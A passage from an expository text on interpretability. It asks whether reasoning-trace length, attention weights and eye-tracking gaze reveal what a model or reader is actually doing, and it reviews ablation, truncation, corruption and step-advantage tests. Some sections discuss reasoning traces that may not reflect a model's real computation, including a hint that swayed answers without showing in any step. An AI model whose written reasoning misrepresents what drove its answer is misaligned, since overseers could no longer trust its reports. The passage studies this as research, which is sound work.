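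Word frequency mostly moved the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so the effects of frequency and landing position are roughly additive. Suppose a fixation at the centre of a common word lasts 240 milliseconds, a rare word adds 20, and landing near an edge subtracts 30. A fixation near the edge of a rare word would then last 230 milliseconds, less than one at the centre of a common word. Averaging over many fixations cancels the effect of landing position if readers land in similar places on both kinds of word, but nothing can remove it from a single fixation.

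The length of a reasoning trace can also depend on where a question appears in an exam. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), models answered multi-question exams with one shared budget for reasoning. They wrote fewer tokens about later questions, and the share they used on the early questions grew as the exams got longer. Someone who compared the trace lengths of two questions from the same exam could mistake the effect of their order for a difference in difficulty.

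### Reasoning tokens and human response times

In 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven kinds, and compared people's response times with the number of tokens the models wrote before answering. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both, and ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the rule to a new grid.

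In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.97 across the averages for the seven kinds of problem, and averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind. The lower figure is better evidence, because the higher one rests on only seven points and the kinds differ in much besides difficulty. An ARC puzzle, for example, takes longer to read than a sum and has a longer answer. A correlation of 0.57 means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variance in the other.

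But even problems of the same kind can differ in length. People take longer to read a long problem, and a model may use more tokens to restate it. Arthur (2026) controlled for length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for some observations. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 problems, choosing between two explanations for each. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The correct explanation was that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

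Problem length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, so Arthur predicted both response times and token counts from length and correlated what was left over. For seven reasoning models, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. The best model explained 35% of the variance that any predictor could have explained, given how much people's response times vary by chance. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20, and its difference from DeepSeek-R1 could easily be due to chance.

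Arthur also had three models solve each problem repeatedly and averaged the token counts:

| | One run | Average of 10–25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The improvement for DeepSeek-R1 wasn't statistically reliable, but the other two improvements were. A single trace is evidently a noisy measure even of how hard a problem is. Averaging may not fully explain the improvements, because the single run always chose the most probable token, while the repeated runs chose tokens with some randomness. At a very high randomness setting, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B fell to 0.22 even with 25 runs.

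The claim that models write more on problems people find harder has good support on several tasks, but not all. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people's response times with models' token counts on 50 items containing made-up words and found no general match, although one model, o4-mini, showed a positive relation.

A shared measure of difficulty also doesn't show what people and models do with the extra time. On the problems that at least three quarters of Arthur's models got wrong, people chose the right explanation 49% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Some of these problems were probably ambiguous, so people may have taken longer because they couldn't decide rather than because the problems needed more steps.

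### Whether the extra tokens do extra work

If the number of tokens measured the amount of processing, adding tokens should improve accuracy and removing them should reduce it. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested this by running GPT-OSS-120B on six of de Varda's tasks at several reasoning-effort settings, including one with no reasoning trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding two-digit numbers as when adding one-digit numbers, though people took longer over the two-digit sums.

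Vankov and his co-authors suggest that developers trained the models on examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions. A model could then reproduce that pattern without doing more processing on harder problems. Their experiment shows that the model could solve most of these problems without the text whose length researchers were measuring, but it doesn't show that this explanation is correct.

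Hu and Wang defend the correlation with a finer comparison. People are slower to add 27 and 45, which requires carrying, than 23 and 45, which doesn't, although the two problems are equally long. In people, the effect is reliable when the numbers appear as digits but not when they are spelled out. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern, which is hard to explain if the model just writes more when a problem is longer. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B didn't match the pattern as well, and with both models pooled, the effect for digits fell just short of statistical significance. Hu and Wang also report that 47 of 48 arithmetic comparisons went in the expected direction, but these are the same 16 comparisons at three effort settings, which hardly changed the length of the arithmetic traces.

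A different test is whether token counts add up. A model given two unrelated problems in one prompt has to do the work of both, so it should write about as much as it does for the two separately. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten reasoning models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems. Most of the models wrote more on harder tasks, but none passed the test with pairs. Token counts can therefore rank problems roughly by difficulty, but 800 tokens need not mean four times as much work as 200.

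### Successful and failed attempts at the same problem

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes differences in difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) did this with the data that de Varda's team released. Models wrote more on the ARC puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were only 0.16–0.30. But within a puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones.

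People's extra time was partly due to extra work on the puzzle. When Wang accounted for the number of changes each person made to the grid, the difference in time between successful and failed attempts fell by about half. Some failed attempts were probably short because people gave up early, but other people made dozens of changes and still failed.

The models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. Compared at equal length, they also contained more hedging, such as "wait" and "hmm", on the ARC puzzles. On a relational reasoning task they contained more repetition, and their share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher. The extra text in failed traces may therefore differ in kind from the text in successful ones.

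Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang compares different models on the same puzzle. The models that solved a puzzle may have been the ones that write less in general. The relational task was also an exception to the pattern, because successful traces there were longer when Wang analysed the models separately from people. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) instead samples many traces from a single model, DeepSeek-R1, for each of a set of competition mathematics problems. On several problems, accuracy rose with the length of the trace, reached a peak and then fell.

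Even this doesn't show that the extra text caused the errors, since a model that has gone wrong may keep writing because it can't find an answer. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random and measuring how accuracy on the same problem changes with the budget. If accuracy levels off while traces keep growing, the extra tokens contribute little.

### A maze solver with a known amount of work

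For most problems, nobody knows how much work a solution requires. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) chose finding a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, where the work can be counted. The A* search algorithm solves such mazes by repeatedly exploring the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. The number of operations it needs measures exactly how hard a maze is for A*.

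The researchers trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, all generated with Wilson's algorithm. For each maze, the model learned to write out every A* operation and then the path. On 1,000 new mazes of this kind, it found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces visibly followed the number of operations A* needed.

They then tested the model on other kinds of maze. The easiest had no walls, so the model only had to move towards the goal. It produced a valid path for 5 of 100 of these mazes, and on some it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. On another type of maze, with walls arranged differently, trace length no longer had any visible relation to difficulty.

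Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs. Their experiment shows that a strong relation between length and difficulty can disappear on unfamiliar problems, so we shouldn't assume that a correlation measured on one set of problems holds for another. The experiment is weaker evidence about models like DeepSeek-R1, because the maze model learned only to imitate traces, without any reward for correct answers. It also nearly always failed on the mazes without walls, so its traces there may have been long because it couldn't find a solution. The researchers compared types of maze instead of measuring how far each maze was from the training data, so their explanation fits the results, but others would too.

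### Removing "wait" and similar words

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs words such as "wait" and "hmm", which look like evidence of reconsidering. They lowered the probability of eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "but", while a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters worked on problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model's traces became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and its accuracy stayed nearly the same at all five levels of difficulty.

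So many of these words appear partly because each makes the next more likely. When the researchers inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. In a trace with ten of them, therefore, one may reflect doubt and the other nine may be repetitions it triggered. The words may still be a useful warning that something has gone wrong, since incorrect responses contained twice as many of them as correct ones.

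The experiment leaves open whether checking is useful. Ding and colleagues removed words such as "wait", but a model can redo a calculation without writing them. Shorter traces also helped because the model ran out of tokens less often. The share of failures that the researchers attributed to excessive reflection or cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%. Some useful checks may have disappeared too, with the gain from finishing more answers hiding their loss.

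### Attention weights that resemble human gaze

Researchers have often looked to human gaze for evidence that attention weights show which words influence a model. If the model puts more weight on the words people look at longer, the weights may seem more believable.

Early comparisons of attention with human gaze gave mixed results. In 2020, Ekta Sood and colleagues compared gaze with the attention of three kinds of network that answered questions about film plots. In two older designs, the networks whose attention was more like human gaze performed better. This was not true of XLNet, a transformer, although it had the best scores. In 2022, Joshua Bensemann and colleagues found strong correlations between how long people looked at words and the attention patterns in the early layers of transformers such as BERT. Larger models didn't have higher correlations. The same year, Oliver Eberle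 and colleagues compared transformer attention with E-Z Reader as predictors of where people look when they read for a specific task. Training the transformers on that task didn't make their attention more like the gaze of people doing it. We would expect it to if both reflected the demands of the task.

These studies mostly concern encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole text. Chatbots use decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, compared one model of each type on two reading tasks. They compared gaze with raw attention weights, attention traced through the layers, and the output's sensitivity to each word. The decoder's correlations with gaze were lower, and it predicted gaze less well.

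Word position could account for part of any such difference. Researchers can score each word by adding up the attention it receives from all positions. Suppose a decoder processes four tokens, and each position spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. The first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, while the last receives 0.25. By this measure, the first token appears about eight times as important as the last, although each position weighted all its available tokens equally. An attention sink at the first token would widen the gap.

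Word length and frequency can also create a resemblance where there is no shared processing. People look longer at long and rare words. Many models split such words into several tokens, and if a researcher adds up the weights on the pieces, long and rare words tend to get more attention as well. The same kind of control that Arthur used for problem length shows how large this effect could be. With *r* for a correlation, the relation between gaze and attention that remains after controlling for word length is:

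remaining *r* = (*r* of gaze and attention − *r* of gaze and length × *r* of attention and length) / √((1 − *r*² of gaze and length) × (1 − *r*² of attention and length))

Suppose gaze and attention have a correlation of 0.6, gaze and word length 0.8, and attention and word length 0.75. The numerator of the partial correlation between gaze and attention, controlling for length, is then 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75, which is zero. Length would explain the whole correlation, even though 0.6 seems substantial. A fair comparison would also control for word frequency and position, and include a baseline that does not use meaning, such as Kliegl's simulated reader.

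If a correlation remained after all these controls, people and the model would probably both be responding to something about the words beyond their length, frequency and position. That still wouldn't show that the model used the words with the largest weights, because a large weight can multiply a value vector too small to affect the output much. A poor match with gaze isn't evidence that the weights fail to show which words the model used, either. For example, people have little reason to look at a comma, but a head that attends to one may be retrieving the content of a whole clause.

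## Causal tests of attention weights and reasoning steps

Suppose we ask two models for 47 × 36, and both write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282 and that the total is 1,692. The first model worked out the product internally before it wrote anything, while the second got it by adding the two numbers it had written. The traces are identical, so we can't tell from the text which model needed the written steps. Trace length might not distinguish them either, because it could rise with difficulty in both models.

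The two models differ when we change the trace. If we replace 282 with 292 before the model writes the total, the second model should answer 1,702, while the first can still answer 1,692. We can't tell which kind of model we have from a correlation, because it only describes what happens when nobody changes the trace.

### What a researcher can change

Researchers can intervene in three places, and each answers a different question.

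| What changes | Example | What an effect on the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | Raise an attention weight, or edit a written step | The answer depends on that weight or text |
| The input | Replace a word in the question | The word influences the answer by some route |
| The internal state | Copy an activation from another run | That component carries information the answer depends on |

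Changing the input can't show whether the visible signal recorded the influence, and changing the internal state can show this only if the researcher also checks what happens to the signal.

A reasoning trace is harder to classify because each written step becomes input for everything that follows. Editing a step shows that the model can use the new text, but the model may not have relied on the original text in the same way. The models Cox and colleagues tested could answer most of the yes-or-no questions without a trace, yet a trace supporting the wrong answer still changed many of the models' answers.

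### Interference from preview masks

Every intervention replaces one thing with another, and the replacement has its own effects. Reading researchers met this problem in boundary experiments, where the usual measure of preview benefit is correct only if the false preview, or mask, is neutral.

For example, suppose readers look at "bear" for 250 milliseconds after seeing it in advance and for 290 after seeing a mask. The measured benefit is 40 milliseconds. If a truly neutral preview would have led to 275, seeing "bear" in advance shortened the look by only 25 milliseconds, and the mask lengthened it by 15.

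Masks can be rows of x's, random letters, invented words or unrelated real words. Vasilev and Angele found in a meta-analysis that masks interfere with reading, and that the interference roughly increases as the mask becomes less like a word. Using a row of x's doesn't remove the problem, because although it contains no misleading word, it is unlike anything a reader expects to see.

Hutzler, Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of parafoveal masks with the incremental boundary paradigm*, used a test that needs no neutral baseline, varying how easily readers could see the mask. If a mask merely withholds information, making it more visible should not lengthen fixations. But fixations on the target word and the word before it became longer as the mask became more visible. Similarly, a 2013 reanalysis by Reinhold Kliegl and colleagues found that random letters led to longer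 gaze durations when the eyes had been closer to them.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing two previews that should interfere equally. To test whether readers get a word's meaning in advance, researchers can show "puppies" or "offices" before "kittens". Both previews are real but incorrect words, so the difference in their effects mostly reflects meaning. This comparison can show what kind of information readers get from a preview, but it doesn't measure the total benefit of seeing the right word.

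### Zeroing, averaging and swapping activations

To test whether part of a model matters, researchers often ablate it, which means replacing its activation with a value that shouldn't carry the relevant information. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses its average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

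A head's output consists of an average that is the same for every text and a deviation that depends on the text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers depend on the average, zeroing the head may damage the answer even if the head carried no information specific to the question.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the methods on a common scale. They gave models pairs of statements that differed in one detail, so that one was true and the other false, and measured a neuron's activation on both:

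dose = (new activation − midpoint of the pair) / half the difference between the pair

In an example with invented numbers, a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint is 4 and half the difference is 1. While the model reads the true statement, a researcher can set the neuron to any of these values:

| Setting | Activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 1 |
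| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint removes the information about truth. Setting it to zero pushes it four times as far towards "false" as a real false statement does. If the two activations had been 4.1 and 3.9, the dose at zero would have been −40. A researcher who zeroes the same neuron on many statements therefore applies a different dose to each without choosing any of them. Similarly, a reading researcher who uses random letters doesn't choose how much the letters interfere.

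Swapping in activations from other inputs can also create states that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Each coordinate comes from a natural state, but the new point is about 1.41 from the origin, which puts it outside the circle.

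Grant and colleagues found such departures from natural states with several common methods. The departures are harmless to most claims if later layers respond as they would to a natural state. They can mislead researchers if they activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, especially if that pathway produces the answer the researchers expected.

The choice of ablation method doesn't always matter. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero, mean and counterfactual ablation on neurons linked to four kinds of task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With all three methods, ablating the neurons linked to one kind of task mainly reduced accuracy on that kind. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from one particular way of replacing the neurons' activations.

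Even a sensible replacement value can be applied in the wrong place. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for GPT-2 small. The code zeroed a slice of the attention block's output, as if each slice belonged to one head. The block has already mixed the heads' outputs by that point, so the code removed part of every head's contribution. When Huang zeroed each head before the mixing, the results barely correlated with the original ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

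Huang then tested the corrected top five heads on a task in which GPT-2 had to continue a repeated sequence of words. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.41, which cuts the probability by about a third. For randomly chosen heads, the average drop was 0.03. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because it was already 99.5% on this task and 0% on the arithmetic problems Huang used for comparison, where an ablation could not lower it any further.

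Like the preview "offices", the random heads are a control. Removing them shows how much harm to expect from removing any head. But removing the five heads didn't clearly harm copying more than arithmetic, and the difference shrank in a larger rerun. The experiment is therefore evidence that these heads affect copying, but not that they specialize in it.

### How backup components hide an effect

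Removing an important component can also have little effect on a model's output, because other components compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed whole attention layers from a language model. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the predicted token's lost score, so the output reflected only about 30% of the direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation for many individual heads in later layers.

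When researchers disable some attention heads, others can compensate. Researchers have studied this most closely in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a key to", which the model should continue with "Anna". A few heads called name movers copy the name to the end. If they are disabled, two kinds of head compensate. Backup heads copy the name more strongly. Negative heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict, lower it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the compensation to two negative heads.

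Compensation by a negative head is easy to mistake for the model repairing itself. Suppose a name mover adds 5 to the score for "Anna", the rest of the model adds 4 and a negative head subtracts 2, which gives 7. If we remove the name mover, the negative head has nothing left to counteract and its contribution goes to 0. The score falls to 4, a drop of 3 instead of 5, only because the negative head no longer subtracts 2.

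Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. To test it, they weakened one or two important neurons gradually, because removing a component completely can't distinguish a released brake from a backup that switches on. A brake should ease off in proportion to the dose, while a backup might do nothing until the loss reaches some threshold. They described each later component by a straight line:

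contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A negative slope means the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 components they tested in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence for brakes on the true-or-false task, but the general claim about self-repair goes beyond that evidence. They chose components whose output related to words like "true" and "false", and on the GPT-2 task only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. *Copy Suppression* also found that backup heads use a different mechanism from negative heads.

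A small effect after removing one component is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant. Researchers can check for hidden effects by removing several components together. For example, if either of two heads can supply the name, the output changes only when researchers remove both.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Two 2019 papers used interventions to argue about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. These networks processed each text in both directions, then used one set of attention weights to combine the resulting word vectors into a prediction.

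They first compared the weights with the effect of small changes to each word. They measured agreement using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means that, ignoring ties, the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For contrast, they tested simpler networks that process each word without its context.

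| Texts | Recurrent network | Network without context |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |

They then changed the weights and kept everything else the same. One network had judged a film review to be negative while attending mostly to "waste". The researchers found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights typically changed the prediction by 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that if "waste" and "was" can both look decisive for one prediction, we can't tell from a heat map of the weights which word was responsible.

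The simpler networks suggest why this happens. A recurrent network's vector at "was" can contain information about "waste" from elsewhere in the review, so moving the weight to "was" may not remove that information. Transformers mix information between positions too. Hospital records that indicated diabetes were an exception. For these, changing the weights often changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record were decisive.

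Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that computes them, so a trained network might never produce such weights. They also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

They first gave every word an equal weight to test whether the networks needed attention at all. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changes in the weights are unlikely to matter on a task where the network doesn't need them. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, and the weights on records without diabetes varied a lot between runs. Very different weights on those records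 are therefore less surprising than Jain and Wallace's experiment suggested.

Next, they successfully trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, although their attention weights differed substantially. But the weights couldn't differ from the original's as much as the ones Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text.

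Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simple network that saw every word without its context:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
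| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently identify informative words, since they helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself. But this doesn't show that the original network relied on those words in the same way. The imitating network may have put its weight on "was" because its vector at that position contained information about "waste". The simple network receives only the word "was" there, so the same weights would be useless to it even if they accurately showed where the imitating network got its information.

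The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different weights can produce the same predictions on some tasks, and say this should worry anyone who wants one faithful account of how a network reached its answer, but they think the weights can still provide a plausible explanation. It is also uncertain how far the original result extends. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train imitating networks for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but this didn't produce different weights on those tasks.

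Recent work often treats attention as one part of an explanation. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) accept that attention weights don't directly determine a transformer's output, but argue that they contain useful information about which tokens influence it. One of their methods multiplies each weight by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in that weight. A large weight on an attention sink would then contribute little to the explanation if changing it hardly affected the output.

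### Raising attention to function words

If attention to a token shows how much a model benefits from it, giving the token more attention should help. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* by adding a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which may help models keep track of earlier text. The largest constant was 2, which multiplies a token's weight by *e*², or about 7.4, before the head rescales the weights to add up to 1. After rescaling, average attention to these tokens was 16–24% higher.

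The models hardly benefited. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 showed no reliable improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B did up to 2.8 percentage points better at short distances and up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A 3-billion-parameter Llama did worse, but that test used only two random seeds.

These are small models, and the researchers confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back. They tested performance at distances of up to about 90 tokens, where attention sinks or the softmax could have offset the increase. The lack of benefit at long range may therefore mean either that more attention didn't help or that the tokens never received it. The short-range results are easier to interpret, and they also show little or no benefit in most of the models.

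Dangal and Shakya contrast this with another experiment, in which they inserted new commas at likely clause boundaries. They conclude that function words help through the information stored at their positions, not through how much attention they receive. Other evidence about commas fits this conclusion, but this experiment supports it less well than they suggest. In GPT-2, inserted commas lowered the probability of a later word by 0.7 percentage points at a distance of 80 tokens, while inserted random words lowered it by 2.9 points. The commas therefore did less harm than the random words, but they didn't help. The random words also went into random places, so part of the difference may come from position.

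They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. But of the two models they cite, OPT-1.3B has attention that falls more slowly and also retrieves distant facts better (84% against 58.5% for the smaller Llama), as we would expect if the rate did matter. A better argument is that both models became more accurate as the distance grew and attention fell, though the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

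### Attention to important sentences

Attention weights carry some information about which parts of a reasoning trace matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared the attention that sentences receive with their causal effects in 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten hard mathematics problems.

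To measure a sentence's effect, they used resampling:

1. Cut the trace off just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Cut it off just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning.
4. Compare the two sets to see how the original sentence changed the final answers and the later sentences.

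Without the third step, a sentence the model almost always writes would seem unimportant, because both sets would contain it. The main advantage of resampling is that the model writes all the text itself, so the comparison is closer to "puppies" and "offices" than to a row of x's.

The researchers also looked for what they call receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The same heads tended to do this across problems and to favour the same sentences as each other. These sentences mostly set out a plan, expressed doubt or checked a result. Sentences that performed calculations received little of this attention.

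Within a trace, sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have a larger effect on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22 (95% interval 0.17–0.30). The correlation is reliable but weak, so ranking sentences by attention would identify the important ones better than chance but would often be wrong. Part of the correlation may come from position, since the researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it gets.

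In a more direct test, they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how this changed the model's predictions for later sentences. The results correlated at 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. We don't expect a perfect match, because blocking attention is meant to measure only the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Blocking also puts the model in conditions that didn't occur in training. The two methods have different weaknesses, so we can be more confident about a sentence that both identify as important.

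### Cutting off and corrupting a trace

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced tests of reasoning traces that many later studies have adapted. In their truncation test, a form of forced answering, the model must answer after only part of the trace. If it already gives its eventual answer, it may not have needed the rest. In their corruption test, they put a mistake into one step before the model continues. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on that step. They found that the influence of the trace on the answer varied widely between tasks, and that larger models often depended on the trace less.

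Truncating a model's reasoning and forcing it to answer can miss the step that led it to the right answer. In one problem from *Thought Anchors*, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first considered 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the right answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Resampling showed that this decision made a correct answer much more likely. Forced answering did not detect this effect, because the model still had to do the conversion before it could give the right answer.

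The choice of test also changed the general pattern. Calculations had the largest effect on the answer with forced answering, while plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effect with resampling. Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply a number that the answer depends on, but once a plan is in place, the model will usually carry out that calculation anyway.

Corruption has the opposite problem of introducing text that the model would probably not have written. In the multiplication example, if the model still gives the right answer after we change 282 to 292, it may have computed the product without using the written steps. It may also have needed those steps but recalculated 47 × 6 without writing the correction. If the answer changes, the model may have used our number only because it was in the text, even though it would have reached the right answer from the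 question alone.

We can separate some of these cases by combining tests. If a model can't answer without a trace but still answers correctly after the trace is corrupted, it has probably corrected the mistake or found the information elsewhere in the trace. Such redundancy would be similar to a backup head, and may explain why replacing single steps did so little damage in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*.

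### Step advantage

Kevin Du and colleagues measure the importance of a step without inserting any text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, published in September 2026, they borrow the idea of advantage from reinforcement learning:

A = Q − V

V is the probability that the model will reach a particular answer if it continues from just before the step, and Q is the same probability if it continues from just after. The researchers estimate each probability from 50 resampled completions. They usually count how often the model reaches the answer that the original trace gave, so they can identify what led to that answer whether or not it was right.

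In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar expressions of doubt. The first, that there might be an error in the setup of the problem, left the probability of the final answer unchanged. The second, that "my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

With 50 completions, an estimated probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.10. An advantage of 0.42 is far too large to be chance, but one of 0.10 could easily be. Testing each step of a 300-step trace separately at the usual 5% level would also produce about 15 false alarms. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting changes in probability across the whole trace, and count a step as consequential only if they are at least 95%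 sure that its effect exceeds 0.1. In one small model with its thinking mode turned off, fewer than 2% of steps qualified.

A model may need a step even if the step's advantage is zero. Suppose a model always writes 47 × 6 = 282 partway through a problem and then nearly always gets the right answer. V already includes the effect of writing that line, so V and Q are both close to 1 and the advantage is about zero. But the answer might be wrong if the line were missing. Advantage measures how much a step changes the chance of a correct answer compared with what the model would usually write next. Truncation and corruption are better tests of whether the model needs the step.

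Advantage can also show how a hint affects a whole trace. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, with and without a hint that suggested an answer. The share of traces with at least one consequential step was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. With the hint, the model agreed with the suggested answer 95% of the time, and in most traces no single step made much difference to the outcome, even if it mentioned the hint.

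### Traces likely to succeed from the first step

Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of a correct answer through entire traces of mathematics problems. They called a trace "high throughout" if the probability was confidently above 50% at every step. Turning on thinking mode, which makes traces much longer, raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's traces that were high throughout from 24% to 61%. Increasing the model's size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with thinking mode off, raised the share from 25% to 39%. Traces that started with a low probability and recovered accounted for little of the improvement.

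The 61% may be somewhat too high. To save computation, the researchers left out thinking-mode traces longer than 600 steps, about a fifth of them. Models tend to write more on hard problems, so the missing traces probably included many that didn't look promising at the start.

Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode and larger size help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", but their measurements don't show this. Every completion from the first step includes all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so a high probability at the start means that the model will reliably solve the problem, though it may need to write out the solution to do so.

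To test whether a model needs to write out its steps, researchers could also force it to answer at the first step. If it is right 90% of the time when it continues writing but only 10% when it has to answer at once, it needs the writing even though its trace is high throughout. The two models that multiplied 47 by 36 could both have traces that are high throughout, but only the first would also get the answer right without writing.

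## How much a signal should change one's judgement

Causal tests require a model that researchers can stop, edit and run hundreds of times. But people often have only one record, such as a reader's fixations on a page or a single reasoning trace, and have to decide how much it should change their view of what the reader or model was doing.

The likelihood ratio measures how much the signal should count:

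likelihood ratio = hit rate / false-alarm rate

The hit rate is how often the signal appears when the process occurs, and the false-alarm rate is how often it appears when the process doesn't. Suppose a model writes "let me double-check" in 90% of the traces where it checks its work and in 90% of those where it doesn't. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so seeing the phrase shouldn't change one's judgement of whether the model checked its work, even though the phrase accompanies most real checks.

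The probability that the process occurred also depends on its base rate, which is how common it is before we look at the signal. In terms of odds (the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it didn't), the rule is:

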